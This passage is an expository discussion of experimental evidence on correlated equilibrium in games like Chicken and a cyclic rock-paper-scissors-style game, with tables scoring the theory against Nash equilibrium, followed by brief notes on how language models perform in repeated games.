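Players can correlate their choices by talking, without a mediator. In a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders (described by Duffy and Feltovich, and by Friedman and colleagues), three players could exchange messages before playing a version of matching pennies. Two of them won 1 each if all three showed the same side of a coin, and lost 1 each otherwise. This pair would average −0.5 each if all three players randomised independently, but 0 if the two secretly agreed on a side chosen at random. The pair's choices were highly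 correlated, which no Nash equilibrium with independent randomising could explain.

Friedman and colleagues removed messages as well as recommendations, to test whether regret alone could lead people to correlated equilibrium. In 24 online sessions, 274 people played either Chicken or a three-action game in which the best responses form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Players kept the same partner for 50 periods and then changed partners, eight times in all. Each player saw either what another action would have earned on the occasions when they used their current one (counterfactual regret) or what each action had actually earned so far (average regret). Some players saw little else, while others also saw their own payoff table and their partner's actions and payoffs.

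In this version of Chicken, a player gains 100 points by going instead of stopping if the partner stops, and loses 100 if the partner goes. The table gives the frequencies over the last 30 periods. An observer who didn't know the payoffs could apply the equilibrium conditions to these frequencies to work out how large the loss could be relative to the gain, assuming that both are positive and the same for both players. The last column gives the result, which can be compared with the true ratio of 1.

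| Information | Regret shown | Both go | One goes | Both stop | Inferred ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Counterfactual | 7% | 85% | 7% | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| Low | Average | 12% | 49% | 39% | About 1.8 |
| High | Counterfactual | 17% | 26% | 58% | None |
| High | Average | 23% | 34% | 44% | None |

With low information and counterfactual regret, the pooled record is a correlated equilibrium that resembles an even traffic light, splitting play about equally between the two pure Nash equilibria. Most pairs had settled near one of these equilibria, and the correlation came from pooling the pairs. We would expect this pattern from regret matching.

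With more information, many pairs learned to stop together. This pays each player 500, compared with an average of 400 from taking turns, but it is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game because either player could gain by going. An observer who treated the rounds as separate would infer the wrong payoffs from these records. No positive gain and loss fit them, but reversing both signs makes the play an exact correlated equilibrium of a game in which each player wants to match the other. A player has good reason to keep stopping if the partner would retaliate, but a regret calculation that holds the partner's actions fixed leaves this reason out.

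The cyclic game leaves little room for such cooperation. Both players get 0 on the diagonal of the payoff table, and in every other cell one gets 100 and the other 200. The only Nash equilibrium makes all nine cells equally likely, so players would land on the diagonal 33% of the time. A correlated equilibrium can avoid the diagonal and raise each player's average payoff from 100 to 150. In the four treatments, players landed on the diagonal between 15% and 22% of the time, and the pooled frequencies satisfy every correlated equilibrium condition. This is the best evidence so far that correlation outside the Nash set can emerge without a signal.

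Even here, individual pairs can differ greatly from the average. Friedman and colleagues also simulated players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's rule or similar ones. Across 500 simulated pairs, every cell off the diagonal was about equally common, but a single pair often spent most of its time in one or two cells. In one run of 20,000 periods, the players stayed in the same cell from about period 2,000 to 4,500, and then in the next one until about period 10,000. They took longer to change cells as their history grew. A theorem about long-run averages is therefore little help in predicting how two people will play if they meet only 50 times.

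Friedman and colleagues fitted several learning rules to individual choices but did not rank them by fit. In most treatments, the more players regretted not using an action, the more likely they were to switch to it. The exception was Chicken with high information and counterfactual regret, where cooperation was most common and the estimated effect of regret on switching was negative.

Hart and Mas-Colell's rule also assumes that the size of a negative regret makes no difference, so a player is no more reluctant to switch when they would lose 200 points than when they would lose 2. Most players did not behave this way. In Chicken with low information and counterfactual regret, the estimated response to negative regret was about 3, while the response to positive regret was close to zero, possibly because pairs who had settled into a Nash equilibrium had little positive regret to respond to.

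Coarse correlated equilibrium has had less success. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) used a game from Moulin and Vial with a pure Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium that is better for both players. Players could either commit to a device that would choose for both of them or choose freely. According to Friedman and colleagues, only a small and declining share chose the device, and play eventually came close to the Nash equilibrium. The experiment tested willingness to commit in advance, not whether players with low external regret reach the coarse correlated set on their own, which is the question that matters for the auction and pricing studies described earlier.

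### Correcting for the size of the set

Correlated equilibrium allows everything that Nash equilibrium allows and usually much more, so it always fits at least as much of the data. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed correcting for this by scoring a theory as the share of observations it gets right minus the share of all possible outcomes it allows, so that a theory allowing every outcome scores zero.

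Friedman and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation. They count a pair as a success if its average payoffs lie in the region that correlated equilibria can produce. They say this region covers 27% of the feasible payoffs in Chicken. That figure appears too low, because they measure the diagonal of the feasible region from 0, whereas the lowest payoff is 100. Measured from 100, the share is one third. The table uses one third for Chicken and their figure of 11% for the cyclic game.

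| Information | Regret shown | Chicken: pairs in region | Chicken: Selten score | Cyclic game: pairs in region | Cyclic game: Selten score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Counterfactual | 57% | +0.24 | 43% | +0.32 |
| Low | Average | 36% | +0.03 | 20% | +0.09 |
| High | Counterfactual | 17% | −0.16 | 35% | +0.24 |
| High | Average | 28% | −0.05 | 29% | +0.18 |

In all four treatments of the cyclic game, correlated equilibrium predicts play better than the size of its set alone would explain. In Chicken, it clearly does so in only one treatment, where most pairs were near a pure Nash equilibrium. A small circle around each pure equilibrium would include many of the same pairs while allowing far fewer outcomes, so Nash equilibrium would probably score higher.

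The score depends on how the researcher measures the size of the set of outcomes the theory allows. In this version of Chicken, a joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither "both go" nor "both stop" is more likely than either outcome in which only one player goes. If we draw the four probabilities at random, with all combinations equally likely, this happens one time in six. The theory therefore allows a sixth of the possible distributions, but a third of the possible payoffs. Play that is far from a correlated equilibrium can also produce the same payoffs as one. For example, a pair who both go 25% of the time and both stop 75% of the time average 400 each, as they would under a traffic light that lets each go alone half the time.

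Another way to correct for size is to compare theories that allow equally large regions. For the cyclic game, Friedman and colleagues drew a circle with the same area as the correlated equilibrium region around the Nash payoffs. The correlated equilibrium region contained more pairs than the circle when players saw counterfactual regret, but not when they saw average regret.

An observer who has to forecast play can avoid the problem of size by choosing one equilibrium and scoring it by log-loss. The maximum-entropy rule does badly on this test. In both of Friedman and colleagues' games, as in the milder game of Chicken earlier, it gives every outcome equal probability, which is also the mixed Nash equilibrium. It therefore misses players' avoidance of the diagonal in the cyclic game, which is what set their play apart from Nash equilibrium.

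In Duffy and Feltovich's game, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium predicts that both players go in 18.7% of rounds, one player goes alone in 56.0% and both stop in 25.3%. The mixed Nash equilibrium predicts 16%, 48% and 36%. The table shows how closely each forecast matches the frequencies that Duffy and Feltovich report.

| Recommendations | Log-loss of maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | Log-loss of mixed Nash equilibrium |
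|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 bits | 1.95 bits |
| Good | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Nash | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Bad | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Very good | 1.99 | 1.95 |

Nash equilibrium predicts best in four cases out of five, though never by much, and treating all outcomes as equally likely gives a log-loss of only 2 bits. Assuming that everyone follows the recommendations predicts worst, because each of the four recommended distributions gives zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred, which makes its log-loss infinite.

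Duffy and Feltovich's players nevertheless had little to gain by changing their behaviour. With Nash or good recommendations, the pooled outcomes satisfy all the correlated equilibrium conditions. In the other cases, replacing one action with the other would have gained a player at most 0.12 points per round, about 2% of the average payoff. This is encouraging for the inverse methods, which assume only low regret. But regret is also zero in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so low regret is no reason to prefer one concept to the other. Neither experiment compared correlated equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium, which is often the more serious competitor because it allows for mistakes.

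### Language models

Experiments with language models have mostly measured regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues gave pre-trained models, including GPT-4, repeated decision problems and repeated games. The models often kept their external regret low, but GPT-4 failed to do so in some simple cases. The researchers then proposed a training objective based on regret, and models trained with it did better in those cases.

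Two models with low external regret could still play like the drivers described earlier who always honk. Researchers could use the same kind of record to test for correlated equilibrium, but they would have to calculate the regret for each action separately.

GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble coordinating without a signal. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in Battle of the Sexes, where it failed to take turns with a partner who alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither study is a good guide to how models behave in 2026.

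Unlike the people in an experiment, AI agents can be copies of one model. If two copies receive the same prompt, they may well choose alike, for the same reason that Aumann's two business school graduates might. This is the wrong kind of correlation for Chicken, because the copies will tend to go together or stop together. An observer could wrongly infer from a record of such play that each player wants to match the other, just as with the cooperating pairs.

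A language model's obedience to a mediator would also, alone, be weak evidence that it responds to incentives, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" treatment would be a useful control. A model that only follows instructions would keep stopping when told to stop, while one that responds to its incentives would learn to go.
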